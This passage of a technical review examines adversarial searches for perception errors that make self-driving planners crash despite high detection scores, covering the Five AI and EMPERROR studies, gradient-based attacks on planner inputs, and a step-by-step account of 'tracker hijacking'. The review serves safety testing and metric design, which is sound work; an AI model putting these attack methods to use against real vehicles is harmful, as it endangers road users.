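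To train the network, Hanselmann and colleagues ran the detector on labelled nuScenes recordings that it had not been trained on. During training, an additional encoder also receives the detector's actual output and works out which values of z would reproduce it. The training penalises differences between the decoder's boxes and the detector's, and between the two encoders' distributions. For the second penalty, the team avoided the standard measure, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, because they saw that it could let σ become large, which would make a limit of three standard deviations too loose to mean much. After training, only the prior encoder and the decoder are used.

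They then tested how closely the model imitates three camera-based detectors, by comparing precision and box errors across all levels of recall. For the detector DETR3D, the gap in precision was 0.038, compared with 0.052 for the best of the simpler models, which has the same design as Five AI's. The position gap was 0.053, compared with 0.116. Without the 128 extra vectors, these gaps rose to 0.051 and 0.115, so nearly all of the model's advantage in these two measures comes from its ability to produce false positives. The paper reports consistent improvements in all metrics, but in its results a simpler model was slightly better on heading for two of the three detectors.

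### Steering the model towards a collision

The planner in these tests is also a neural network. It learned to imitate human drivers, and it converts the list of boxes, the map, the car's speed and an instruction such as "turn left" into a path for the next 3 seconds. The attack looks for values of z that produce a list for which this path hits something. It maximises

C = −d + λ · Σ log p(z)

where d is the smallest distance between any point on the planned path and the true centre of any other object at that time. Making d smaller increases C. The sum is the log-probability of the hidden variables under the prior, so the second term falls as the errors become more unusual. The weight λ is 0.1. In addition, no number in z may move more than κ standard deviations from its mean, with κ set to 1, 2 or 3.

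The procedure for one scene is:

1. Set all of z to the mean.
2. Compute the gradient of C, which gives the direction in which a small change to z raises C fastest, and take a step that way.
3. Return any number that has passed the limit of κσ to the limit.
4. Check whether the planned path now overlaps the box of another object. If it does, the attack has succeeded. If not, continue for up to 100 steps.

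Hanselmann and colleagues run up to five such trials per scene. After each trial, they remove its target from the distance calculation so that the next trial aims at a different object.

The limit keeps any one number from becoming extreme, and the penalty discourages too many numbers from being unusual at once. Moving one number by one standard deviation lowers its log-probability by 0.5, which worsens C by 0.05, as much as a path that passes 5 centimetres further from the target. Moving it by three standard deviations worsens C by 0.45, which is still small. But moving all 32 numbers of one vector to the limit of three standard deviations would worsen C by 14.4, the equivalent of 14.4 metres. Such a combination would be extremely rare under the prior, even though each number is within its limit.

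This method needs a planner that the tester can differentiate. The cost depends on the planned path, the path on the boxes, and the boxes on z, so by the chain rule

∂C/∂z = ∂C/∂path × ∂path/∂boxes × ∂boxes/∂z

The middle factor measures how much the path changes if a box moves slightly. When the planner is a neural network, standard software can compute this factor, but only with access to the network's internals. Without that access, a tester could change the hidden numbers one at a time and see how the path changes. A scene with 30 objects has 158 vectors containing about 5,000 numbers in total, so each step would take about 5,000 runs of the planner instead of one forward and one backward pass.

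Access alone is not always enough. IDM is a short formula with simple derivatives, but its output jumps when the vehicle in front disappears from the list and the formula switches to the next vehicle. Such a jump cannot be detected from the slope on one side of it.

A tester can sometimes attack a differentiable stand-in for the planner and hope that the failures carry over to the original. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) uses this approach to generate dangerous traffic and describes such transfer between models as "well documented but partial". Its stand-in contains a frozen copy of part of the target planner, so its approach still requires some access to that planner.

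Rempe and colleagues had already searched the hidden variables of a learned model to alter the movements of other vehicles. *Synthesizing Adversarial Visual Scenarios for Model-Based Robotic Control* (Agarwal and Chinchali, 2022) extends the chain of gradients in the other direction, to the camera. It passes the cost of a robot's movements back through the controller, the planner, the perception network and an image generator to find images that make the robot perform badly. A distance penalty keeps each image's hidden variables near those of a real one. Retraining the robot's perception and planning on these images improved control in unfamiliar conditions by up to 36.2%. The method requires every component, including the controller, to be differentiable, but it produces an image rather than just an edited list of objects.

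### Choosing between a high score and a plausible error

| | Sadeghi and colleagues | Hanselmann and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starts from | A crash with one object missing | The detector's typical errors |
| Judges errors by | Perception score | Plausibility for one detector |
| Needs from the planner | Its outputs | Its gradients |
| Tests | A whole drive | One 3-second plan |
| Cannot express | Phantoms, wrong sizes or speeds | Errors chosen to build up over several frames |

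A list can score well without being plausible, and vice versa. A list in which a car jumps from side to side by 40 centimetres in alternate frames scores well, but few detectors would produce it. Camera-based detectors often miss distant cars, so a list without them is plausible but scores badly. An EMPERROR attack therefore doesn't show that a car can crash with nearly perfect perception.

The Five AI search simulates the whole drive, so it can place a two-second gap where it does the most harm. EMPERROR creates the errors for each frame separately. Hanselmann and colleagues find in their demonstrations that its boxes still remain consistent from frame to frame, but the attack changes only one frame and examines only the resulting plan. It therefore cannot find errors that develop over several frames, such as a car that drifts slowly out of its lane on the list, or one that disappears just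 long enough for the tracker to drop it. Its cost function also covers only collisions, while the Five AI search can use any driving rule that a simulator can check.

Judging errors by plausibility doesn't require gradients. Warner, Eddy and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles*, attacked a commercial truck planner as a black box by adding noise to the perceived position of the nearest vehicle as it cut in. Their noise model, a normal distribution whose spread grows with distance, represents the largest error a safety specification would permit. They did not fit it to any detector.

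One of their two methods, adaptive stress testing, trains a program by trial and error to choose the noise at each moment. The program receives a higher reward for likelier noise. If a run ends without a collision, it receives a fixed penalty plus an amount proportional to the closest distance between the vehicles. The program can therefore learn which noise brings the vehicles closer together even while the truck is driving safely. Their other method repeatedly generates noise sequences, keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together, and retrains a generative model on those.

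Random sampling from the noise model caused no collisions in 2,000 runs. Adaptive stress testing caused a collision in 94.6% of 300 runs and the generative model in 3.1%, but the generative model's noise was far more probable. The penalty for not crashing largely controls this trade-off. In preliminary tests, raising it from 500 to 10,000 increased the collision rate from 45% to 96% and made the noise much less likely. The reward had no hard limit like κ, so a large enough penalty could make even very improbable noise worthwhile. Neither method could remove the vehicle from the list, which is the kind of error the Five AI search starts with.

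## What did the attacks achieve?

In each of five simulated drives, the search by Sadeghi and colleagues found object lists that made the ego vehicle crash. In four of the five, the highest-scoring of these lists had an NDS of at least 0.96. Hanselmann and colleagues looked for plausible errors instead of high-scoring ones, and raised the share of plans that end in a collision from about 3.5% to about 6%.

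### Five drives in CARLA

The constrained optimiser of Eiras and colleagues drove three of the scenarios, in which the car has to choose a path as well as a speed:

- Overtake: pass a stationary car while another car approaches in the oncoming lane.
- Left turn: turn left at a T-junction, across oncoming traffic.
- Right turn: turn right at a T-junction into the near lane, avoiding other traffic.

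IDM, which controls only the speed, drove the other two:

- Lane following: stay behind a car that travels at a constant speed.
- Overtake-follow: stay behind a car that itself overtakes a stationary one.

In the simulated drives, the planner received the cars' true positions, with errors added, through the Kalman-filter tracker. BEVFusion did not run in the simulator. Its scores on nuScenes recordings and the error model that imitates its mistakes provided the standard for normal perception.

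The detector was a strong choice for 2023. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022) report in *BEVFusion* that it ranked first on the nuScenes leaderboard at the time. Later detectors have slightly outperformed it. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports a mean average precision of 68.5% for BEVFusion and 72.1% for the newer GAFusion.

The Five AI team had tuned the driving system until it survived 100 random draws from the error model in each scenario, so BEVFusion's typical mistakes don't usually crash this car. But the test is not very demanding, because a system that crashed in 1% of drives would still pass it more than a third of the time in any one scenario.

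### The scores of the failing lists

Each search began with the crude failure that comes from deleting one car for part of the drive, and then tried to raise either NDS or NDS-t. These are the sequences it ended with:

| Scenario | Score maximised | Missed / detected | Mean position error (m) | Mean heading error (rad) | NDS | NDS-t |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lane following | NDS | 148 / 327 | 0.06 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
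| Lane following | NDS-t | 63 / 410 | 0.55 | 0.05 | 0.78 | 0.88 |
| Overtake-follow | NDS | 67 / 615 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Overtake-follow | NDS-t | 35 / 674 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Overtake | NDS | 22 / 706 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| Overtake | NDS-t | 2 / 339 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | NDS | 27 / 600 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| Right turn | NDS-t | 6 / 807 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
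| Left turn | NDS | 1 / 389 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Left turn | NDS-t | 1 / 383 | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.97 |

The most striking crash happened in the left turn, where the list missed one of 390 chances to detect a car and the detected cars were off by an average of 6 centimetres and about 2 degrees. The tracker can easily fill in a single miss, so the crash must have come mainly from misplaced boxes.

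The attack was weakest in lane following, where the search for NDS still left 148 of 475 detections (31%) missing and the score was only 0.81. Sadeghi and colleagues suggest that this scenario is harder to attack because the ego vehicle only has to adapt its speed to the cars in its lane. That may be right, but each scenario had only one planner, so the experiment cannot fully separate the effect of the task from that of the planner. IDM alone does not explain the result, since it also drove the overtake-follow scenario, where a failing sequence reached 0.96.

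The second phase of the search made a large difference in some scenarios and almost none in others. When it maximised NDS, it reduced misses from 48 to 1 in the left turn and from 70 to 27 in the right turn, but only from 69 to 67 in overtake-follow. In overtake-follow, the search for NDS-t found a sequence with a higher NDS (0.96) than the search for NDS itself did (0.94). In the left turn, the search for NDS found a better NDS-t than the search for NDS-t did. Both searches therefore missed better sequences, and a more thorough method would probably raise some of these scores.

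For the NDS-t attacks, the original paper's percentages for the missed share are too small by a factor of ten, presumably because someone misplaced a decimal point, so its counts are more reliable. The paper reports less than 0.06% in the left turn and the overtake, and 0.074% in the right turn. The counts give 0.26%, 0.59% and 0.74%, respectively, which are still very low.

### Working out a score by hand

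The left-turn score is easy to rebuild from the NDS formula, because average precision here is close to the share of cars detected:

0.5 × 389/390 + 0.1 × [(1 − 0.06) + (1 − 0.04) + 1 + 1 + 1] ≈ 0.99

The reported value is 0.98. The estimate is slightly too high because it counts every detected box as correct at all four matching distances, but a box off by 70 centimetres fails at the half-metre distance. About a dozen such boxes would account for the difference. This is consistent with an average error of 6 centimetres, because most of the 389 boxes have no error.

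The last three scores, for size, speed and attributes, are perfect by design, because the search could introduce errors only in a box's position and heading. Those errors lowered the left-turn attack's score by just 0.01.

With an average precision of 0.65, after rescaling the recall range, the same arithmetic gives 0.82 for the lane-following attack on NDS. The reported score is 0.81. For the lane-following attack on NDS-t, the estimate is 0.87 but the reported score is 0.78. The average position error in that attack is 55 centimetres, so many boxes must have failed at the stricter matching distances. The search had put the car back on the list of detected objects, but often in the wrong place. As a result, NDS-t, which penalises long unbroken gaps, was higher than in the attack on NDS (0.88 against 0.86), while NDS was lower (0.78 against 0.81).

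Some of the NDS-t values don't fit the published formula. In the lane-following scenario, the crude failure has 172 misses among 465 chances, and the method as described deletes one car for one unbroken stretch, so the longest missed fraction should be at least 0.37. With an NDS of 0.79, the NDS-t could then be no higher than 0.71, but Sadeghi and colleagues report 0.85. The crude failures in overtake-follow and the right turn have the same problem on a smaller scale. The team's code may have measured the gaps differently, but the paper doesn't explain the discrepancy. The NDS values are better evidence because they do follow from the counts.

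### Better than a real detector?

Sadeghi and colleagues compared these scores with the ones BEVFusion achieved on real recordings. Most of the attacks scored above the 99th percentile of BEVFusion's scores, and most of those that maximised NDS-t beat every score it achieved on the nuScenes validation set. At face value, the planner crashed with perception so good that a leading detector rarely matches it.

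The comparison favours the attacks more than it should. BEVFusion's published NDS of 0.714 on the validation set is the wrong reference point for its normal performance here, because it averages over ten classes and the experiment counts only cars. *Fusion4CA* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists BEVFusion's average precision as 89.2% for cars, but 65.3% for bicycles and 30.4% for construction vehicles.

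They don't give its box errors for cars alone. One source that does is deepdatamininglearning's *Bird’s-Eye-View (BEV) Detection Tutorial*, a set of online course materials whose author retrained the detector. The errors for cars were 0.18 metres in position, 0.155 in size, 0.06 radians in heading and 0.24 metres per second in speed. With full marks for attributes, as in the Five AI experiment, the score is

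0.5 × 0.892 + 0.1 × (0.82 + 0.845 + 0.94 + 0.76 + 1) ≈ 0.88

This figure is rough. The retrained detector was a little weaker than the original, with an average precision of 86.7% for cars, so the original's box errors may be slightly smaller. Still, the figure suggests that BEVFusion's ordinary score for cars is a little under 0.9. The lane-following attack scores below that, and the attacks in the other four scenarios score above it.

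Much of the attacks' advantage over BEVFusion comes from mistakes that a real detector makes and the search does not. The search concentrates its errors on one car and scores almost perfectly on the rest, whereas a real detector makes small errors on nearly everything. Errors in size and speed lower BEVFusion's score by about 0.04. With the same errors, the left-turn attack's score would fall from 0.98 to 0.94. BEVFusion loses about another 0.05 because it misses some cars and reports others that aren't there.

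The traffic also differs, because the nuScenes scenes are crowded, with many vehicles distant or partly hidden, while the simulated drives involve only a few cars. The 99th percentile is also a less reliable benchmark than it sounds. If each of the 150 validation scenes contributes one score, it depends on the best one or two scenes.

A fairer test would first give every car in the simulation a typical BEVFusion error, drawn from the perception error model, and then search for the few additional errors that cause a crash. The resulting lists would probably score close to the detector's usual level instead of above it. That would still be a serious finding, since a developer who accepts normal BEVFusion output would accept those lists too. But the crashes might not still happen, because random disturbances often undo these attacks.

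The percentile comparison supports the conclusion that no NDS threshold BEVFusion could regularly meet would have rejected most of these lists, which is what matters most for using NDS as a safety test. It does not support the broader claim that the attacks contain milder errors than BEVFusion's real output.

### A small experiment with frozen traffic

Five drives, each with one planner, are enough to prove that a planner can fail on perception inputs that score well, but far too few to show how common such failures are across scenarios or planners. The results also cover only cars. Pedestrians and cyclists move differently, and detectors find some of them less reliably.

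The search could not add phantom cars or alter the reported speeds. These limits can only have weakened the attacks, so they are no reason to doubt the failures it found.

The frozen traffic is a more serious concern, because a human driver who sees a car turning across the road would probably brake and might avoid the collision. Sadeghi and colleagues believe the frozen traffic made little difference, but they give no figures to support this.

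*AETHER* (2026) presents a test environment reconstructed from real drives and reports results for four other planners. Each planner drove the same scenes twice, once with traffic that replayed its recorded movements and once with traffic that reacted. Across the 656 pairs of runs, reactive traffic lowered the rate of collisions that were not the ego vehicle's fault by 0.28. Of the 200 such collisions with vehicles in the replayed traffic, 98% were rear-end. The rate of collisions that were the ego vehicle's fault hardly changed, with a difference of +0.04 (95% interval from −0.02 to 0.10).

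A car that turns left into the path of oncoming traffic or hits the car ahead is normally at fault. If the same pattern holds for Five AI's planners, the frozen traffic did not cause most of their crashes. The evidence is indirect, because the planners in *AETHER* were different and received no adversarial object lists.

### EMPERROR on recorded traffic

Hanselmann and colleagues avoid the problem of perfectly perceived bystanders because EMPERROR produces perception errors for every object in the scene. They also use recorded nuScenes traffic instead of staged scenarios.

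The attacks imitated three camera-only detectors: DETR3D, BEVFormer and StreamPETR. Such detectors are less accurate than BEVFusion. In the comparison by Liu and colleagues, BEVFormer has an NDS of 0.517 on the validation set, against 0.714 for BEVFusion. The experiment tests how much harm a detector's plausible mistakes can do when they occur in the worst combination.

For each detector, the team trained a separate copy of the planner on that detector's output, which gave the planner a chance to learn to cope with its usual mistakes. They then tested it on scenes that none of the models had seen in training. The table gives the share of scenes in which the planned 3-second path hits another object. The last three columns show the attack at each limit κ on the hidden variables, with the relative increase over the most typical errors in brackets:

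| Detector | Real detector output | Most typical errors | κ = 1 | κ = 2 | κ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DETR3D | 3.40% | 3.56% | 4.27% (+20%) | 5.09% (+43%) | 5.88% (+65%) |
| BEVFormer | 3.20% | 3.36% | 4.47% (+33%) | 5.27% (+57%) | 6.20% (+85%) |
| StreamPETR | 3.40% | 3.58% | 4.77% (+33%) | 5.35% (+49%) | 6.28% (+75%) |

The first two columns are for checking how well the model imitates the real detector. The model's most typical errors lead to almost the same collision rate as the detector's output, so the imitation is good enough that the planner behaves much the same with either.

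The relative increase of "up to 85%" in the paper's abstract is the BEVFormer result at κ = 3, where the attack adds 2.8 collisions per hundred scenes. At the same setting, it adds 2.3 for DETR3D and 2.7 for StreamPETR. Even at κ = 1, which keeps every hidden variable close to its usual value, it adds between 0.7 and 1.2.

The attack failed in about 94% of scenes, even with access to the planner's gradients and up to five attempts per scene. Many of those scenes may have contained nothing the car could plausibly hit within 3 seconds. The Five AI search succeeded in all five of its scenarios, but it could delete a car outright and had a whole drive to cause a crash. Its scenarios also all placed other cars in or near the ego vehicle's path.

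It is also unclear how many of the original collisions were caused by perception errors. Hanselmann and colleagues report no run in which the planner received a perfect object list, so some of the 3.4% may have come from bad plans it would have made anyway. This doesn't affect the increase under attack, since only the perception errors changed. But the planner was not safe to begin with, whereas Five AI's planners completed every scenario when perception was normal.

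The attacks mostly changed the planned speed rather than the direction. In some scenes the planner braked suddenly, and in others it accelerated while the traffic around it stood still. Hanselmann and colleagues suspect that the planner had learned a bias towards driving straight ahead, which is common in recorded driving. If so, the failures partly reflect its training data, and another type of planner might have different weaknesses.

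To check whether the successful attacks depended on unusually large errors, they also compared the sizes of the errors in attacks at κ = 3 with those of the errors DETR3D made on the same recordings. The attack errors had a similar or smaller median and spread. This is better evidence of realism than the percentile comparison in the Five AI study, because it covers errors on all objects. But it compares only the sizes of the errors, so it does not show that DETR3D would ever make the same combination of errors in the same scene.

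The collision rates come from an open-loop test, in which the car never drives the plan. On the road, the planner would receive a new list a fraction of a second later and might correct its first mistake, or that mistake might lead to worse ones. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey, gives this as a basic reason why open-loop results disagree with those from closed-loop tests, where the planner faces situations created by its own driving rather than a human driver's.

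*LaWanle* (2026) cites closed-loop safety tests of two well-known driving models, in which UniAD collided with a stopped, oncoming or crossing vehicle in 89% of runs and VAD in 93%. It also cites a comparison of 20 learned driving policies in which better open-loop scores did not reliably lead to better closed-loop driving.

Recorded traffic can also exaggerate the danger of sudden braking. A car behind the ego vehicle keeps to its recorded path and runs into the ego vehicle's planned position, although a real driver might have slowed down. Hanselmann and colleagues don't say how many of the additional collisions happened this way. The rise from about 3.5% to about 6% therefore measures how sensitive the plan for the next 3 seconds is to plausible errors, and it can't be converted into a number of crashes per drive.

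## How can a nearly perfect score go with a collision?

In Five AI's left-turn scenario, the ego vehicle crashed although its object list missed only one detection in 390 and misplaced the cars by an average of 6 centimetres. Sadeghi and colleagues did not run separate tests to isolate the cause of each crash, so the likely causes must be inferred from how the score, the tracker and the planner work, and from other experiments on each of them.

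### A few boxes among thousands

A perception score averages over every object and every frame, but a crash can depend on one object for a second or two. Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h) towards a stopped car 40 metres ahead, and its brakes respond 0.3 seconds after the car appears on the list. To stop in time, it must brake at

a = v² / (2(R − 0.3v))

where v is its speed and R is the distance to the car. This is the simplest case of a calculation in *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving*, which also grades the severity of the braking and sets the physical limit at 10 m/s². If the car is missing from the list at first and the ego vehicle keeps its speed, the requirement rises quickly:

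| Time missing (s) | Distance left (m) | Braking needed (m/s²) | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 3.2 | Moderate |
| 1 | 25 | 5.5 | Critical |
| 1.5 | 17.5 | 8.7 | Imminent |
| 2 | 10 | about 20 | Impossible |

The self-driving car must start braking within about 1.6 seconds to avoid a collision. If it starts after 2 seconds, it hits the other car at about 11 m/s (39 km/h), even with the hardest possible braking. With a planner that speeds up on an empty road, as IDM does, it would hit the other car even harder.

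Suppose this happens in a 20-second clip with ten cars, recorded at ten frames per second. The clip contains 2,000 boxes and the detector misses 20 of them, so recall is 99%. If every other box is perfect, the NDS is 0.99, and NDS-t, which penalises long gaps, is still 0.95. With twenty cars, recall would be 99.5%.

Averaging can also make large errors look small. In the left turn, the average error over 389 boxes was about 6 centimetres in position and 2 degrees in heading, but the search could misplace only the roughly 50 boxes it had restored. The average error for those boxes was therefore about half a metre and nearly 20 degrees. Sadeghi and colleagues also saw that the errors cluster at times when the ego vehicle is close to the car it hits.

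Most mistakes by real detectors have little effect on driving, so a score based on all of them mainly reflects harmless ones. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics* applied its braking calculation and two related measures to three detectors on the nuScenes and Argoverse 2 driving datasets, and between 65% and 93% of the errors fell below its thresholds for a critical error.

The exceptions can be serious. In one nuScenes scene, BEVFusion put no box within 2 metres of the true centre of a car directly ahead for 38 frames, or about 19 seconds. At one point, avoiding that car by braking alone would have required the full 10 m/s², although a gentle lane change would also have worked. A planner might still have received a box just outside the 2-metre limit and coped with it.

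### Gaps and drifting tracks

The braking example leaves out the tracker, which in the Five AI system keeps a car on its list of tracked objects for one second after the detector loses it. If the tracker was already following the stopped car, a 2-second gap in detection would hide the car from the planner for only 1 second. Hiding it for 2 seconds would take 3 seconds of misses, or 30 boxes out of 2,000, and recall would still be 98.5%. If the detector had never found the car, the tracker would have no track to fill the gap.

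During a gap in detections, the tracker's assumption of constant velocity holds for a parked car but not for one that starts to brake. If the car in front brakes at 6 m/s² just as the detector loses it, then after 0.8 seconds the tracked position is almost 2 metres too far ahead and the tracked speed is nearly 5 m/s too high. Soon after, a new detection would be more than 2 metres from the predicted position, so the tracker would not match it to the old track.

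Small position errors can do similar damage without any gap. Suppose three successive frames, a tenth of a second apart, place the stopped car 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 metres too far away. The car then appears to be moving away at 3 m/s. If the tracker passed on that speed, the braking required from 40 metres would appear to be 2.0 m/s² instead of 3.2. All three boxes would still count as correct at three of the four matching distances in NDS. A Kalman filter gives each new measurement only partial weight, which reduces the effect by an amount that depends on the filter's settings.

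Sadeghi and colleagues noticed a pattern of this kind in their attacks. The misplaced boxes came in clusters close together in time, and the centres of these clusters shifted step by step. They interpret this as targeting the tracker, but don't say how many attacks showed the pattern or how far the tracks moved. Their tracker also received the true speeds of the other cars, so the shifts may have worked mainly by moving the tracked position.

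This weakness in trackers was already known. Jia, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling Detection Alone is Not Enough*, called its exploitation "tracker hijacking". Their tracker used camera images at 30 frames per second. In the recommended settings, it deleted a track after 60 frames without a match and accepted a new object only after 6 frames of steady detection. Erasing a car from the tracker's output by hiding it from the detector would therefore take 60 frames in a row. Hijacking is much faster:

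1. The attacker alters the image so that the detector loses the true box and reports a similar one, shifted slightly to the side.
2. The tracker matches the shifted box to the car's existing track and infers a sideways velocity.
3. The attack stops, but the track keeps moving sideways.
4. The true box returns too far from the track to match it, so the tracker treats the car as a new object.

The false track can then last for 2 seconds, and the real car is missing for the first 0.2 seconds after its box returns. Jia and colleagues tested this on 20 video clips, counting an attack as successful if the returning box no longer matched any existing track. Attacking three frames worked almost every time, while erasing the box for the same three frames worked at most 25% of the time. No car was driving on the tracker's output, so the experiment did not test whether the corrupted tracks would cause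 a crash. Five AI's tracker accepts a new object after one detection, which removes the 0.2-second delay but not the false track.

Detectors can also cause tracking errors without an attacker. In *Towards Stable 3D Object Detection*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2024) show a case in which a parked vehicle's box shook from frame to frame and the software predicted that the vehicle was about to merge into traffic. In another case, a flickering box led to a wrong match and an abnormal speed. They compared accuracy with stability for eleven detectors on the Waymo Open Dataset and found no evident correlation between the two.

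But the paper's own figures for vehicles show a correlation of about 0.83 between a detector's accuracy and the steadiness of its boxes. More accurate detectors were generally steadier, but there were exceptions. TransFusion, the most accurate of the eleven, was less stable than six of the others.

### Too far or too near

NDS measures how far a box is from the true position but not in which direction. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (Liao, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with two predicted boxes for a truck ahead. Both have the same overlap with the true box and the same position error, but one is too far away and leaves the near end of the truck uncovered. The planner may treat that part as free road.

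In the earlier example, suppose the list places the stopped car 1 metre too far away throughout the approach, and the planner aims to stop exactly at its bumper. The ego vehicle brakes slightly too gently and hits the car at about 2.5 m/s (9 km/h). If the list places the car 1 metre too near, the ego vehicle stops a metre short. Planners usually leave a margin, and the 2-metre standstill distance from the IDM example would absorb this error. The direction of the error matters once the error is larger than the margin, or when other errors have already used up the margin.

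In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly, Bolatbek and Smaiyl (2025) simulated attacks that made obstacles appear further away or nearer than they were. When obstacles on a highway appeared 20% further away, braking started 0.5 seconds late on average, and the time to collision fell below 1 second in 18.7% of runs. In stop-and-go traffic, making obstacles appear nearer increased emergency braking by 46.2%, reduced the average speed by 8.1% and increased the minimum distance to obstacles.

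Boxes that are too near can also cause harm. Deng, Qi and colleagues (2021) point out in *Revisiting 3D Object Detection From an Egocentric Perspective* that a box that sticks out too far can make the planner brake suddenly, and the car behind may then hit the ego vehicle.

Deng and colleagues at Waymo and Google also measured how poorly box overlap reflects the risk of collision. They enlarged the ego vehicle's outline by 80% and recorded every time an object touched it, according to either the detector's boxes or detailed laser measurements of the object's surface. The average overlap between the detected and true boxes was 0.903 when both showed contact and 0.904 when only one did. An error measure based on the distance from the ego vehicle to the object's edge averaged 11 centimetres in the first group and 16 in the second. In some cases, a box with almost perfect overlap was still wrong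 by at least 30 centimetres at the edge that mattered, partly because boxes don't follow a car's rounded corners.

In *Improving the Safety of 3D Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving*, Liao, Cheng and colleagues (2022) require a predicted box to fully cover the object as seen from the ego vehicle and to be no further away than the object. They reason that the planner will then react at least as safely as it would to the true position. They add that this holds only for a single frame, because a tracker can still infer the wrong motion from a series of boxes that are all too near. For example, if an error shrinks from 1 metre too near to zero over half a second, a stationary car appears to be moving away at 2 m/s, even though every box meets the requirement.

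The effect of direction is therefore well supported for simple braking, but its role in the Five AI crashes is unknown. The search shifted boxes in random directions and kept only changes that preserved the crash. This should favour dangerous directions, but Sadeghi and colleagues do not report which directions remained.

### Decisions at a threshold

In the braking example, a small error in distance changes the required braking only slightly. But when a planner has to choose between going and waiting, a small error can change the whole manoeuvre. Suppose a left turn takes 4 seconds, and the planner turns only if the oncoming car is at least 4.5 seconds away, which is 67.5 metres at 15 m/s. The ego vehicle waits if the list places the car at 67 metres and goes if the list places it at 68 metres.

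To cause a crash, the error must both lead the planner to the wrong choice and use up its half-second safety margin. A position error would have to reach 7.5 metres to use up that margin, but a fairly small speed error is enough. If the oncoming car is 60 metres away and the list gives its speed as 13 m/s instead of 15, it appears to be 4.6 seconds away when it is really 4.0, so the ego vehicle turns with no time to spare.

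Correct information may come too late once the self-driving car has begun the turn, because stopping halfway leaves it across the oncoming lane. Five AI's optimisation-based planner replans once a second, so a car moving at 15 m/s can travel 15 metres before the next plan corrects a mistake.

The design of that planner makes such jumps plausible. Eiras and colleagues use a simplified first stage that is a mixed-integer program, an optimisation in which some variables must be whole numbers and so can represent either-or choices. The nonlinear solver in the second stage tends to stay close to its starting point, so if the first stage's solution has the car go ahead of the oncoming one, the second stage will probably refine that choice rather than reverse it. A slightly different object list could also keep the solver from converging, and the car would then need a fallback such as emergency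 braking in place of a normal plan.

*Adversarial Attacks on Optimization based Planners* (Vemprala and Kapoor, 2020) studies similar sensitivity in drone planners. These planners repeatedly adjust a path to lower an objective function, which includes a penalty for being near obstacles. Vemprala and Kapoor looked for obstacle positions that give the problem a high condition number, the ratio of the largest to the smallest curvature of the objective function around the solution. When this ratio is large, a small change in the obstacle's position can change the path a lot, and the planner may need many more steps or find no path at all. In a simple two-dimensional test, a single obstacle in certain places was enough to make the planner fail. However, their attacks moved a real obstacle, and the planner received its exact position. Their planners also penalized collisions, while the one by Eiras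 and colleagues treats avoiding them as a hard constraint.

The threshold explanation is therefore an inference for the Five AI planners. The study supports it with the finding that small random changes to a failing list often prevented the crash while the score stayed high, as expected if the list lay close to a boundary between two decisions. But Sadeghi and colleagues don't compare the plans on either side of such a boundary, so they don't show that a changed decision caused the crash.

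Ganiuly and colleagues provide more direct evidence for simpler software. Their simulated car had two rule-based controllers with fixed thresholds. One started emergency braking when the time to collision fell below 1.2 seconds, and the other, adaptive cruise control, kept the car at least 1.8 seconds behind the one in front. The team inserted errors into the detector's output, which then went through a simple tracker. They did not attack a real sensor.

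When the car in front disappeared for more than 0.4 seconds on a highway, 27.3% of the runs ended in a collision. Braking began 0.6 seconds late on average, and the minimum time to collision fell from 1.9 to 0.7 seconds. The collisions came after the car reappeared. Ganiuly and colleagues explain that the controller treated it as a new object and restarted its assessment of the danger, so braking could be delayed for longer than the car had been missing.

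A delay of 0.6 seconds can turn many safe stops into crashes. If emergency braking starts 1.2 seconds before impact at 6 m/s², the hardest braking in the normal runs, the ego vehicle can avoid a collision at closing speeds of up to 14.4 m/s. If braking starts 0.6 seconds later, the limit falls to 7.2 m/s.

The exact collision rate is less reliable than this mechanism. The team ran each of six scenarios 120 times without errors but does not say how many times it ran them with errors. That number can't also have been 120, because 27.3% of 120 is not a whole number. The team doesn't name the simulator. It also reports a minimum time to collision of 1.6 seconds across all the normal runs, yet says that 6.1% of those runs involved emergency braking, which has a threshold of 1.2 seconds. Both figures can be right only if the perceived time to collision was sometimes shorter than the true one.

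In the same experiments, detections that came and went in alternate frames made the input keep crossing a threshold. The car switched repeatedly between braking and accelerating in 52.4% of runs, and in 61.2% when another vehicle cut in. Ganiuly and colleagues found that this happened even when the individual errors were small. Their controllers only regulate speed, though, so the experiments cannot show how often a similar error would make a planner turn or overtake when it should have waited.

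## Do perception scores predict safe driving, and can better ones be designed?

Averaged over many drives, cars with higher-scoring detectors crash less. Schreier and colleagues showed this by testing 16 detectors, one at a time, in the same simulated car. But a car can still crash in a single scene where its detector scores high. Several research groups have designed metrics that focus on the errors most relevant to driving. Some of these metrics would catch more of Five AI's constructed errors than NDS does, but a tester could use the same search to construct errors that they miss.

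### Sixteen detectors in one car

The 16 detectors came from eight lidar-based designs. Schreier and colleagues trained each design for 72 hours and also kept a copy from halfway through training, to make the detectors' behaviour more varied. A tracker and PlanT, a neural planner, turned each detector's boxes into a path. The CARLA simulator gave the car its lane and the state of the traffic lights directly, and only the detector changed between versions. Each version drove 36 routes of about 1.5 kilometres in dense traffic.

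The team counted collisions and recorded CARLA's driving score, which combines the share of the route completed with penalties for collisions and traffic violations. They then correlated both results with each detection metric, using one average per detector. A correlation of 1 would mean that the 16 points lie exactly on a straight line. These are the values without their signs:

| Metric | Correlation with driving score | Correlation with collisions |
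|---|---|---|
| NDS | 0.852 | 0.907 |
| Average precision | 0.805 | 0.903 |
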